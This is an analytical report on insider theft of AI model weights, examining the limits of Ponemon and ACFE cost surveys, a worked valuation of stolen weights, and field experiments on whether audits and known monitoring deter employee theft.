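The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, regularly surveys organisations about what insider incidents cost them. Its latest report, *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations and finds that the cost of responding to insider security incidents is rising. The average cost per organisation was $19.5 million in 2025. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* breaks this down into $10.3 million for negligence or mistakes, $4.7 million for malicious insiders and $4.5 million for stolen login credentials.

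The total is therefore a poor measure of theft by staff. Malicious insiders account for only about a quarter of it, and not all of them steal data. The stolen-credential category covers outsiders who pose as employees. All the organisations had experienced at least one material incident in the past year, so the average doesn't describe a typical company either.

The survey also mainly measures the work of dealing with an incident, not the value of what the thief took. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) defines an insider incident as one that results in the "diminishment" of an organisation's core data, networks or systems. That definition fits a deleted database better than a copied file. A rival could obtain a copy of a company's weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company could report a few million in investigation costs, or nothing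 if it never discovered the theft.

DTEX, which sells products for managing insider risk, paid for the survey and benefits if the reported costs are high, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Its announcement, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), credits "mature insider risk programs" with reducing losses but also reports that average costs rose by 20% over two years.

Surveys of this kind have another weakness, which Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, set out in a study for Microsoft Research. When a few victims bear most of the losses, a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of losses. They use wealth as an example and model it with a Pareto distribution, a standard description of very unequal quantities. The share *W* that belongs to the top fraction *P* of the population is

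W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where α is lower the more unequal the distribution. For US wealth α is about 2.32, so the richest 1% hold about 33%. A survey of 1,000 households would have to estimate that third of the country's wealth from about ten answers.

Cybercrime losses can be even more concentrated. In a 2007 survey of phishing, the mean loss was $857 and the median was $200. In a Pareto distribution with that mean and median, 1% of the victims would bear 59% of the losses. If the costs in Ponemon's survey were equally concentrated, three or four of its 354 organisations would account for more than half the total.

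A few unchecked answers can greatly change a survey's estimate of losses. Florêncio and Herley note that mistakes and exaggerations don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single false claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion to an estimate for the whole US adult population. A 2006 government survey of identity theft excluded two respondents' answers, which would have added $37.3 billion and tripled its estimate.

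Their examples mostly concern individuals, and Ponemon doesn't scale its average up to a national total, so the error would not be multiplied in the same way. A few answers can still dominate the average, though. The average may also be too low to represent the risk to model weights. If the largest losses fall on a handful of AI developers, a survey of 354 organisations may include none of them.

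### A worked valuation of stolen weights

The following example uses invented figures. A developer spends $500 million on the final training run of a model, which then earns a margin of $200 million a month. A rival obtains the weights on release day. The theft costs the developer 5% of its margin until other companies catch up four months later.

Avoided development cost is at least $500 million if the rival would otherwise have had to repeat the run at the same cost. It would be higher with the salaries, experiments and failed runs that came before. The developer's lost profit is

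$200 million × 5% × 4 months = $40 million

Avoided cost is thus more than 12 times lost profit. Avoided cost includes everything needed to build the model, while lost profit includes only the customers who leave during the four months when the theft gives the rival an advantage. The developer still has the model and 95% of its margin. The two figures would match only if the developer lost 62.5% of its margin over those four months.

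The developer would want at least $40 million for sharing the weights, and the rival would pay at most $500 million, so a licence fee could fall anywhere between those amounts. The midpoint is $270 million, but there is no reason in the example to assume that the two sides would settle there. The employee who copied the file might have accepted $2 million.

Each figure could also be wrong. The 5% is the weakest input because nobody can observe how many customers would have stayed without the theft. Avoided cost is easier to document but may overstate the rival's gain. If the rival could have downloaded an equally good model four months later, the theft saved it four months, which may be worth much less than $500 million.

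### How the value changes with time

The four-month lead in the example is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by about four months. The developer in the example loses $10 million in profit for each month of its lead that theft takes away, so a theft two months after release would cost it $20 million, and a theft after four months would cost it nothing. The $500 million development cost would be the same in either case, so it is an especially misleading measure of loss for an older model.

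The decline may be less steep than that. Open models may match a closed model's test scores without matching its reliability, and customers don't all switch as soon as an alternative appears. Weights stolen before release could be worth more because the thief would have a longer lead. Any methods the thief can infer from the weights may also stay useful after newer models replace the stolen one.

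A model's price can fall when better competitors appear, but the danger from misuse may not, because it depends on what the model can do. A model that can help someone break into computer networks can still do so after customers have switched to a better one. It may even become more dangerous if cheaper computers allow more people to run it.

Stealing a model adds little danger once anyone can download one that is equally capable in the abilities that matter for misuse. A four-month lag on general tests doesn't establish that the two are equal in those abilities. The open model's developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, while the stolen weights may come from an internal version without safeguards. The danger can also fall as defences improve, for example when software companies fix the weaknesses that a model can exploit. The danger and the model's earnings can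 therefore decline at different times, and a developer that relaxed its controls as soon as a model stopped earning money could be doing so too early.

### What the measures imply for spending

A simple rule is that a control is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

most worth spending per year = reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss per theft

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a control cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 2%, that responding to a theft would cost $5 million, and that misuse of the model would cause $10 billion in harm to other people.

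| Measure of loss | Loss per theft | Most worth spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and response | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Owner's lost profit | $40 million | $400,000 |
| Avoided development cost | $500 million | $5 million |
| Harm to third parties | $10 billion | $100 million |

A developer concerned only with its own finances should add its lost profit to its response costs, which would justify spending up to $450,000 a year on this control. It should also include any lasting damage to its reputation or share price, without counting the same lost sales twice. It shouldn't base its budget on the $500 million, because that is not its own loss.

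Avoided development cost is more useful for judging how hard someone might try to steal the weights. A buyer that would save $500 million could afford to offer an employee far more than $2 million, or finance a long, careful operation. The payment an employee might accept matters for deterrence, because the risk of losing a career or going to prison has to outweigh it.

A government would have reason to include harm to third parties, which in this example would justify more than 200 times as much spending as the developer's own losses. The $10 billion estimate is far less certain than the other figures because there is no data from a comparable theft, and a small change in the assumed chance of a catastrophe could greatly raise or lower it. But a developer that treats this harm as zero will spend too little on controls if the true figure is large.

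## What do surveys of fraud cases show about controls?

A company can work out what a control is worth only if it knows how much the control reduces theft. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), organisations that carried out surprise audits, for example, lost half as much per fraud as those that didn't. The survey can't show how many frauds a control prevents, because every organisation in it had suffered one. The smaller losses may also come largely from catching thieves sooner, which may not reduce the loss when someone copies a set of weights in one night.

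### How the survey works

ACFE is a professional body for people who investigate fraud. In 2025 it asked certified examiners to describe the largest case of occupational fraud each had investigated since January 2024. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal gain by deliberately misusing the employer's resources, such as through false expense claims, bribery or theft of stock. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

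The median loss was $104,000, but the mean was $1,457,000, even after ACFE capped the most extreme values. ACFE mostly compares medians because a few large frauds pull up the mean. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

The examiners also reported which of 18 controls the organisation had at the time of the fraud. This timing is a strength of the survey, because 80% of the organisations changed their controls afterwards. For each control, ACFE compared the median loss and duration of fraud at organisations with and without it. Six of the controls are shown here.

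| Control | Share of organisations with it | Median loss with / without | Difference | Median duration with / without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 55% lower | 10 / 18 months | 44% shorter |
| Data monitoring and analysis | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 53% lower | 9 / 16 months | 44% shorter |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 50% lower | 8 / 16 months | 50% shorter |
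| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 49% lower | 8 / 12 months | 33% shorter |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% lower | 12 / 17 months | 29% shorter |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 7% lower | 8 / 12 months | 33% shorter |

Management review means managers check the accounts, transactions and procedures they are responsible for. Job rotation and compulsory holidays put an employee's work in someone else's hands for a time, and that person may notice irregularities. A hotline can be a web form or an email address as well as a telephone line.

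### Frauds that never happened

These figures may not reflect the benefit of a control that prevents frauds. In an invented example, 100 companies without surprise audits suffer 50 frauds a year, and 100 similar companies with surprise audits suffer 10. Each fraud costs $100,000. The audits cut total annual losses by 80%, from $5 million to $1 million, but a survey of fraud cases would show no benefit because the median loss per fraud is $100,000 in both groups.

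The sample also depends on which organisations hire fraud examiners. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) acknowledges that some of its findings probably reflect how often different kinds of organisation hire examiners rather than how often they suffer fraud.

Asking examiners for their largest case adds another distortion, because the largest of 20 frauds will usually be bigger than the largest of five. The reported loss therefore depends partly on how many cases the examiner investigated. In the 2026 survey, 29% of examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the past two years, while 41% had investigated five or fewer. If examiners at organisations with many controls also handle more cases, the controls would look less useful than they are.

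### Background checks and accomplices

ACFE asked about background checks separately from its list of 18 controls. In 64% of cases, the organisation had checked the perpetrator before hiring them, and 88% of those checks showed no warning sign. The other 12% showed at least one, but the employer hired the person anyway. In the 2024 survey, 84% of checks were similarly clean.

The survey includes only people who were hired, so it leaves out applicants whom employers rejected because of a check. The 88% figure is therefore not the rate at which checks fail. If employers rejected everyone with a warning sign, 100% of the thieves in the survey would have had clean checks, no matter how many thieves the checks had kept out.

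A clean background check is weak reassurance, because most perpetrators had nothing relevant to find. Of those surveyed, 88% had never faced a fraud charge and 85% had no known history of discipline for fraud. Only 10% had been with the organisation for less than a year when they committed the fraud, which fits Martin and Mercer's view that most known insiders turned after joining. The usual checks, on employment history and criminal record, would also be unlikely to identify an engineer whom a competitor recruits three years after the check.

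An accomplice can defeat multi-party authorization by approving the theft. Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get past controls more easily, although larger schemes may simply need more people.

The 49% is probably too high for the theft of files. Corruption featured in 45% of the cases and often involves a second party, such as a supplier who pays a bribe, but a supplier can't usually approve access to a company's systems. In the Carnegie Mellon sample of intellectual property thefts, only about 19% of the thieves colluded with another insider. People can also get around controls without an accomplice. In 19% of ACFE's cases, the examiner's main explanation for the fraud was that someone had overridden existing controls.

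### Differences between organisations

Organisations with a control differ from those without it in other ways, such as size. A hotline existed at 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 85% of larger ones. Based on ACFE's case counts, small organisations made up nearly 60% of those without a hotline and about 7% of those with one.

Size alone probably explains little of the gap in losses, because the median loss was $126,000 at small organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. But each of the 18 controls was less common at small organisations. Comparing organisations with and without a hotline therefore also means comparing organisations with and without audits, training and a fraud team.

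The thief's position makes a much larger difference. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, and ordinary employees $50,000. It is plausible that owners commit more of the frauds at organisations with few controls, because owners help decide what controls to have. Losses at those organisations would then be higher even if controls had no effect. ACFE's comparison doesn't adjust for who committed the fraud.

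Some of the results are hard to explain as effects of the control itself. Organisations with a code of conduct had 50% lower losses, the same difference as for surprise audits, but a written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Only 12% of the organisations lacked a code, and they were probably unusual in other ways. Organisations with employee support programmes, such as counselling for family or money problems, had 36% lower losses but took just as long to detect fraud. Support may make desperate people steal less, but it could equally be a sign of a well-run employer.

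Data monitoring raises a similar doubt. Although 49% of the organisations had it, automated monitoring first detected only 3% of all cases. Even if all of those cases came from organisations that reported having it, monitoring would have detected only about 6% of their frauds, too few to halve the median loss. It may have helped in other ways, by pointing auditors and managers to suspicious transactions or by discouraging larger thefts. If it didn't, much of the 53% difference in median loss must come from something else about these organisations.

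A company also can't add the benefits together. ACFE reports that, on average, the presence of a control reduced losses by 37%. If each of the 18 controls really did this independently of the others, an organisation with all of them would lose

0.63^18 ≈ 0.02%

of what an organisation with none would lose. A $200,000 fraud would shrink to less than $50. The 18 comparisons must therefore be largely measuring the same differences between organisations, again and again.

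### Changes between editions

The differences also change considerably from one survey to the next.

| Control | Lower median loss, 2024 | Lower median loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 63% | 50% |
| Management review | 60% | 55% |
| Data monitoring and analysis | 50% | 53% |
| Hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 24% | 7% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 23% | 49% |

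Job rotation had the smallest difference of all 18 controls in 2024 and the fifth largest in 2026. It is unlikely to have become twice as effective in two years.

The change for hotlines came entirely from organisations without one. Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) and in both later editions. Without a hotline, the median was $200,000 in 2022 and 2024, then $150,000 in 2026. These are all round numbers, and in 2026 half of the 18 medians for organisations with a control were exactly $100,000. Examiners probably report many losses as round estimates, so a small change in the sample can move a median from one round number to the next. ACFE's tables give no margins of error for judging such a change.

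Other organisations repeat these percentages. An Australian government page, *Digest the Occupational Fraud Report 2024*, lists surprise audits, audits of financial statements, hotlines and data analysis as four controls associated with at least a 50% reduction in both loss and duration. In the 2026 survey, only surprise audits still reached 50% on both measures. The direction of the differences is more consistent than their size, since all 18 controls were associated with lower losses in both editions. But a bias present in every edition would produce the same consistency.

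### Losses that grow with time

Most of the frauds in the survey went on for months, and the longer ones cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months, $100,000 for those detected after seven to 12 months, and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. For a thief who takes a steady amount,

loss = amount taken per month × months until detection

This example, with invented figures, shows how a control could halve losses without preventing any fraud. Two groups of companies suffer identical frauds, in which an employee takes $10,000 a month. Companies in one group carry out surprise audits and find the fraud after eight months, when each has lost $80,000. The others find it after 16 months, when each has lost $160,000.

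| | With surprise audits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds per company | 1 | 1 |
| Months until detection | 8 | 16 |
| Loss per fraud | $80,000 | $160,000 |

ACFE's real figures for surprise audits are close to this. The median loss was $74,000 over eight months with the audits and $149,000 over 16 months without them, or about $9,250 and $9,300 a month. Thieves seem to have taken money at about the same rate in both groups. Dividing one median by another is only a rough method, because the two may come from different cases. For management review, the monthly loss was lower with the control, at about $8,400 compared with $10,300, so faster detection doesn't explain the whole difference in losses.

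Detecting embezzlement faster is still worth paying for. In the invented example, it saves each company $80,000. But that saving doesn't show that the audits deterred anyone from stealing, which experiments on audits can test much more directly.

Detecting a theft sooner may not reduce the loss when the stolen asset is model weights. The developer in the invented example lost $40 million in profit in the four months after a rival obtained its weights, so it would have lost the same amount whether it discovered the theft after eight months or 16.

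To prevent the loss, the developer has to catch the thief before he finishes copying the file or passes it on. If an egress limit stretched the copying over 100 days, an alarm on day 60 could stop it, but one after eight months would be far too late. Eight months was the shortest median fraud duration that ACFE found with any of the 18 controls. A company that guards weights therefore needs controls that work in hours or days, and the survey provides almost no evidence about those.

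Faster detection can still help against someone who steals repeatedly. Ding uploaded Google's files over about 11 months, so Google would have lost fewer of them if it had noticed in the first month. Losses would also grow over time if an employee copied each new model as the developer finished it. Early discovery may also let the owner go to court before a rival has built a product.

### Few cases resemble the theft of weights

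The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) would class theft of weights as noncash misappropriation, the theft or misuse of assets other than money. This category covers 549 cases, or 23% of the total, with a median loss of $75,000. But it includes both goods stolen from a warehouse and confidential customer information, and ACFE doesn't report them separately. Noncash theft was most common in manufacturing (41% of cases) and retail (39%), which suggests that much of it was stock. In the technology industry, it occurred in about 22 of 89 cases (25%).

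Loss figures may be unreliable even for the cases that did involve information. A company can value missing stock from its invoices, but the loss from a copied customer list depends on which measure the examiner uses. For financial statement fraud, ACFE has examiners report the amount of the misstatement, but its methodology includes no equivalent rule for copied information.

Only 15 perpetrators worked in research and development, up from nine in 2024. Their frauds caused a median loss of $137,000, but we can't tell what they stole just by knowing their department. Some may have padded their expenses or taken bribes from suppliers.

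These 15 cases are also too few to test any control. If hotlines were as common among them as in the whole survey, about 11 of the organisations had one and four did not. ACFE doesn't publish medians for groups of fewer than ten cases, so by its standard the group without hotlines would be too small for even this simple comparison.

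## Do audits and known monitoring deter theft?

Field experiments suggest that audits and monitoring deter theft when people know about them. Most of the studies below found reductions of between about 8% and 30%, and at one hospital an email warning cut repeat snooping in patient records by 95%. Unlike the fraud examiners' survey, most of these studies compare how much people steal with and without a control, so their results include the thefts it deterred. But they mainly concern repeated small thefts, and none tested whether controls deter an engineer who could copy one very valuable file.

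### A simple model of deterrence

Economists often model a thief as someone who weighs the gain from a theft against the risk of punishment, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. Let G be the gain from the theft, S the penalty and p the chance of getting caught. A thief who gets away with it gains G, while one who gets caught gives up the gain and also loses S. On average, the theft brings him

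(1 − p) × G − p × S

This is above zero only if

p < G / (G + S)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer could sell a file for $1 million, and that getting caught would cost him $4 million in lost earnings, legal fees and time in prison. The threshold, meaning the chance of getting caught at which he breaks even on average, is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At 10%, he gains an average of $500,000 from the theft, and at 30% he loses the same amount. Doubling the penalty would lower the threshold to 11%, and a buyer who offered $4 million would raise it to 50%.

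The formula assumes that a thief who gets caught loses his gain. That is reasonable for stolen cash, but someone who sells a copy of a file may have hidden the buyer's money before he is caught. If he keeps the gain even when caught, the threshold rises to G / S, which is 25% in this example.

The model also leaves out most of what keeps people honest. Conscience can be added as a cost, C, that the thief bears whether or not he is caught. The threshold then becomes (G − C) / (G + S), so a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter an engineer who would pay $500,000 to avoid the guilt. Someone whose C is larger than G won't steal even when nobody is watching. Loyalty to an employer or colleagues works the same way. Ideology can have the opposite effect, since someone who believes model weights should be public may see stealing them as a duty.

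Coercion changes the result even more. If someone threatens the engineer with harm worth T unless he steals, the threshold is (G + T) / (G + S). Once the threatened harm T is as bad as the penalty S, the threshold reaches 100%, and even certain detection will not deter him.

People also misjudge p, their chance of getting caught, and deterrence depends on their estimate rather than the true figure. A company that catches 40% of thieves won't deter one who thinks it catches 5%. A company can therefore increase deterrence by telling staff about monitoring it already has. Several of the experiments below test this by changing how likely people think they are to get caught.

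### Audits of public spending

The best-known experiment on audits, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Before construction began, Olken told villages in randomly chosen areas that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The other villages faced the usual audit risk of about 4%.

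Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. He counted the difference between the estimated cost and the village's reported spending as missing money. This method avoids the problem that better detection can make recorded theft rise while actual theft falls.

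In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or 30% of the original level. In one version of the analysis, the estimate for roads alone fell to 4.8 points, which chance could plausibly explain, but the estimate that included related works such as drains and retaining walls stayed at about nine points.

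Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages during construction and again afterwards, while others expected a visit only after the road was finished. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, and his engineers took their measurements before the final audits began.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, although the simple model predicts that a certain audit should stop anyone who fears the penalty. This happened because an audit doesn't always lead to punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and would rarely prove a crime. The chance of punishment, p, is the chance of an audit, multiplied by the chance that it finds proof, multiplied by the chance that someone acts on the proof. Hypothetically,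 if an audit is certain but finds proof only one time in five, and half of those findings lead to a penalty, p is only 10%.

Olken's results support this explanation. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from exposure, and his estimates suggest that audits would cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

Some officials may also have changed how they profited from the projects. The auditors didn't check whom a project employed, and officials in villages that expected an audit gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence of a switch, because there can be honest reasons to hire a relative. If officials did hire relatives in place of stealing, the fall in missing money overstates the benefit of the audits.

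Since 2003, Brazil has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities its federal auditors visit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. Both groups had the same chance of being selected in the later lottery, so a higher actual risk of audit can't explain the difference.

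The reduction in corruption may instead come from what mayors believed about the risk. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors can't know how often future audit lotteries will take place, so they learn from their own audits and those of others. In municipalities with local media, an additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. It is hard to attribute this reduction to auditors removing corrupt officials, because they hadn't visited the municipalities where corruption fell.

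Consequences mattered in Brazil too. An audit made later legal action 20% more likely, and mayors' fear of legal consequences accounted for an estimated 72% of the fall in corruption. That estimate depends on the assumptions of a statistical model, so it is weaker evidence than the 8% fall itself, which comes directly from comparing municipalities.

A moderate risk of an audit can also change behaviour. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which Brazil's auditors told 120 municipalities that they would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised the risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

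### Monitoring of employees

Officials who handle public money differ from company staff in many ways, and many fear losing an election more than losing a job. Two studies of private employers are more relevant to a company that monitors its own staff.

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever it pays. They varied how closely an employer checked the work of telephone call-centre staff, some of whom fabricated reports of donations. A significant fraction of the staff behaved as the model predicts, but many others didn't respond to changes in monitoring. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general. A formula with the same G and S for everyone would not capture this variation.

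The other study, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), examined about two years of sales records from 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed theft-monitoring software. The software looked for known tricks, such as when a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink on the computer to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and keeps the first customer's money. Managers received a weekly report naming staff whose transactions looked suspicious.

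The researchers didn't assign the software at random, but the supplier said its installation schedule didn't depend on how much each restaurant's staff stole. The supplier also ran the software on records from before each installation, so the researchers could measure theft in the same way before and after managers began to receive reports.

Theft flagged by the software fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, so it doesn't look like a brief reaction to something new. The software flagged only blatant cases, and managers believed total theft was considerably higher.

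Most of the fall in theft came from the same employees stealing less. When the researchers compared each employee with their own earlier record, theft fell about as much as it did across the restaurants as a whole. Managers were reluctant to dismiss thieves, partly because training replacements is expensive, and many seem to have told staff about the software or let the news spread. Employees with a record of theft were more likely to leave, apparently by choice, which helps the restaurant but may pass the problem to their next employer.

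Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, or that the software also stopped a lot of theft it couldn't identify. We can't tell how much each contributed. The software looked for only six kinds of theft, so if a waiter switched to stealing food from the kitchen, it would have recorded a drop in theft.

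### Email warnings at a hospital

The trial closest to the theft of digital assets concerned hospital staff who opened patients' electronic records without permission. Like an engineer browsing files, they used a system their job gave them access to, and the original records stayed in place. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports the trial, which took place at a large American academic hospital that already had software to monitor who opened which records.

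Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 members of the medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to view. The hospital randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the same night. The email said that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so differences in punishment can't explain the results.

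| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat incidents | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat incidents involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |
| Average incidents per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The share who did it again was 95% lower in the warned group. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between four people and 90. The four repeat incidents in the warned group happened 20 to 70 days after the first, so the warning didn't wear off within days for most people.

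The trial also shows how little monitoring may achieve when staff don't notice it. The hospital recorded both groups' activity with the same software. Employees who received no email had no sign they had been seen, and 40% repeated the unauthorized access. This comparison is better than one with an unmonitored hospital because the only planned difference between the groups was whether employees received the email.

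The paper leaves some doubt about how the hospital formed the groups. Its title calls the trial nonrandomised, but its methods section says the hospital selected the warned group at random. The paper doesn't explain how the hospital did this or compare the two groups' jobs or earlier behaviour. Its statistics section also includes an unrelated sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs, which probably comes from another paper. Poor selection could have distorted the result, but it would have to be very poor to produce a gap this large. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

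The reason the warning worked is less clear. The email told staff that the hospital could see what they were doing and that it was wrong. The hospital's rules prohibited looking up relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation, but some staff may not have known this or taken it seriously. Almost all the repeat incidents involved the same patient, which suggests that people were following a particular case. A nurse who checks her mother's test results may stop once she learns that it isn't allowed, even if she doesn't fear punishment. To separate the two explanations, a trial would need a third group that received only a reminder of the rule.

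A survey at a medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on staff's intention to follow the rules when they perceived more computer monitoring. People who feel watched may need less reminding of the penalty. The survey measured intentions, which people can overstate, and it didn't use a representative sample.

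Some warned staff may also have found another way to get the information, such as asking a colleague on the patient's ward to look it up. The software might treat the colleague's access as legitimate. The trial used the same software to select employees and to count repeat incidents, so it would have missed any method the software couldn't detect.

The trial's biggest limitation for a company guarding a valuable file is that it included only employees who had already opened a record they had no right to see. At the rates in the table, warning all 444 employees would have resulted in about 452 incidents, 58% fewer than the roughly 1,087 expected if the hospital had warned none of them. But both totals include each employee's first incident. If each had copied a model's weights that first time, the emails would have arrived too late. The trial doesn't show whether announcing the monitoring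 to all staff in advance would have prevented those first incidents.

An early warning could still stop a thief who explores before he copies, or who takes files over several months, as Linwei Ding did at Google. A warning after his first upload might have deterred Ding, though he may have been harder to deter than a nurse snooping out of curiosity.

### When monitoring backfires

Monitoring can also make people behave worse. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which monitored people were more likely to commit offences such as stealing equipment, deliberately working slowly and cheating on a test. Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct, which may explain why they broke more rules.

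In an interview with BRINK News, Thiel described a "strong correlation" between monitoring and misconduct at work. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, because companies may monitor most closely where people already steal. The experiment in which people cheated on a test avoids this problem, but those people risked much less than their careers.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found a similar effect in a laboratory game. One player could require a minimum contribution from another or let them choose the amount. Most players contributed less when the first player imposed a minimum, and many of those who did saw it as a sign of distrust. The game measured generosity towards an employer and gave players no way to steal, so it is better evidence that controls can damage goodwill than that they cause theft.

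*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more open and less invasive. These findings are compatible with the restaurant study, which examined software that looks for specific kinds of theft rather than software that tracks how hard people work.

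Whether monitoring deters theft or backfires probably depends on how much it adds to the restraints people already have. In the restaurants, theft was common, so monitoring could prevent a lot of it. The software also targeted theft directly, and waiters could recover some of their lost income through tips. In the laboratory game, most players would have been fairly generous without the control, so it could add little and risked reducing their goodwill. A company whose staff are nearly all honest is more like the game in this respect, although a single theft could harm it far more than a loss of goodwill.

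Whether staff think the monitoring is fair matters too. Thiel and colleagues found that people who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility when monitored. The published version of *Cleaning House* discusses fairness as one of several possible reasons for the rise in restaurant sales, and honest waiters may well have welcomed software that caught colleagues who stole. Staff are more likely to accept a log of everyone's access, including executives', to a few valuable files than a program that photographs junior engineers at their desks.

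Explaining the reasons for monitoring may not make it acceptable. According to *Ethical Systems' Workplace Surveillance*, a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton found that heavy monitoring made a company seem less ethical to job candidates, and that the usual justifications did not change this. Candidates may also be less likely to accept an offer, which could hurt an AI developer because it competes for a small number of engineers who can easily work elsewhere.

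Official monitoring can also replace informal monitoring. Olken also encouraged residents in his Indonesian villages to attend meetings and question how officials had spent the money, but this had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) built on his experiment and found that encouraging residents substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect vanished where an audit was under way. People may see less reason to watch for theft themselves when they think an auditor will do it. If engineers react the same way, a company that installs monitoring could lose some of the reports it would otherwise have received from colleagues.

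### From petty theft to a single valuable file

Under the deterrence model, evidence on petty theft doesn't transfer easily to theft of weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a waiter can pocket $20 but would lose a job worth $5,000 to him if caught. His threshold is 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4%, so a 5% chance of detection is more than enough to deter him. The engineer with a $1 million buyer has a threshold of 20%, so at the same 5% chance, his theft is still well worth attempting.

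Repetition makes the gap wider. If each theft carries a 2% chance of detection, someone who steals every week for a year has a chance of getting caught of

1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 65%

An engineer who copies a file once faces only the 2%. Frequent thieves also have time to notice that their employer is watching and to adjust, as the restaurant staff seem to have done over three months. Monitoring can deter a one-time thief only if they know about it before the theft.

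The size of the reductions is also hard to apply to the theft of model weights. A waiter can respond to monitoring by stealing 22% less, and village officials can skim less from a road project, but an engineer who wants to run a stolen model needs essentially all of its weights. The averages in these studies combine people who stopped stealing with people who stole less, so a 30% reduction in money stolen doesn't mean a 30% reduction in the chance that someone steals. The hospital trial counted the people who reoffended, which is closer to what an AI developer needs to know, but it left out first offences.

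Technical skill probably weakens deterrence further. Announcing monitoring can raise a waiter's estimate of p even if the company rarely acts on what it finds, because the waiter may have only a vague idea of what the software detects. A software engineer may know which logs exist and whether anyone reads them, in which case the company would need to make detection likely in practice to deter theft.

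Some lessons should still apply to skilled staff. Logging can deter people only if they know about it, though secret logging may still help investigators. The results in Indonesia and Brazil suggest that consequences have to follow detection. Staff also have to hear about those consequences. Many companies handle insider incidents privately, which protects their reputation but gives other employees little reason to expect punishment. The effect of audits on neighbouring municipalities in Brazil suggests that telling staff about past cases could help, although none of these studies tested that inside a company.

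Known monitoring is most likely to deter people with little to gain. Some of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases took files with no specific plan for them. An engineer who does this is more like the hospital staff than like a spy. He has no buyer and may half believe that the work is his, so a clear rule and a message soon after the first suspicious download could be enough to stop him.

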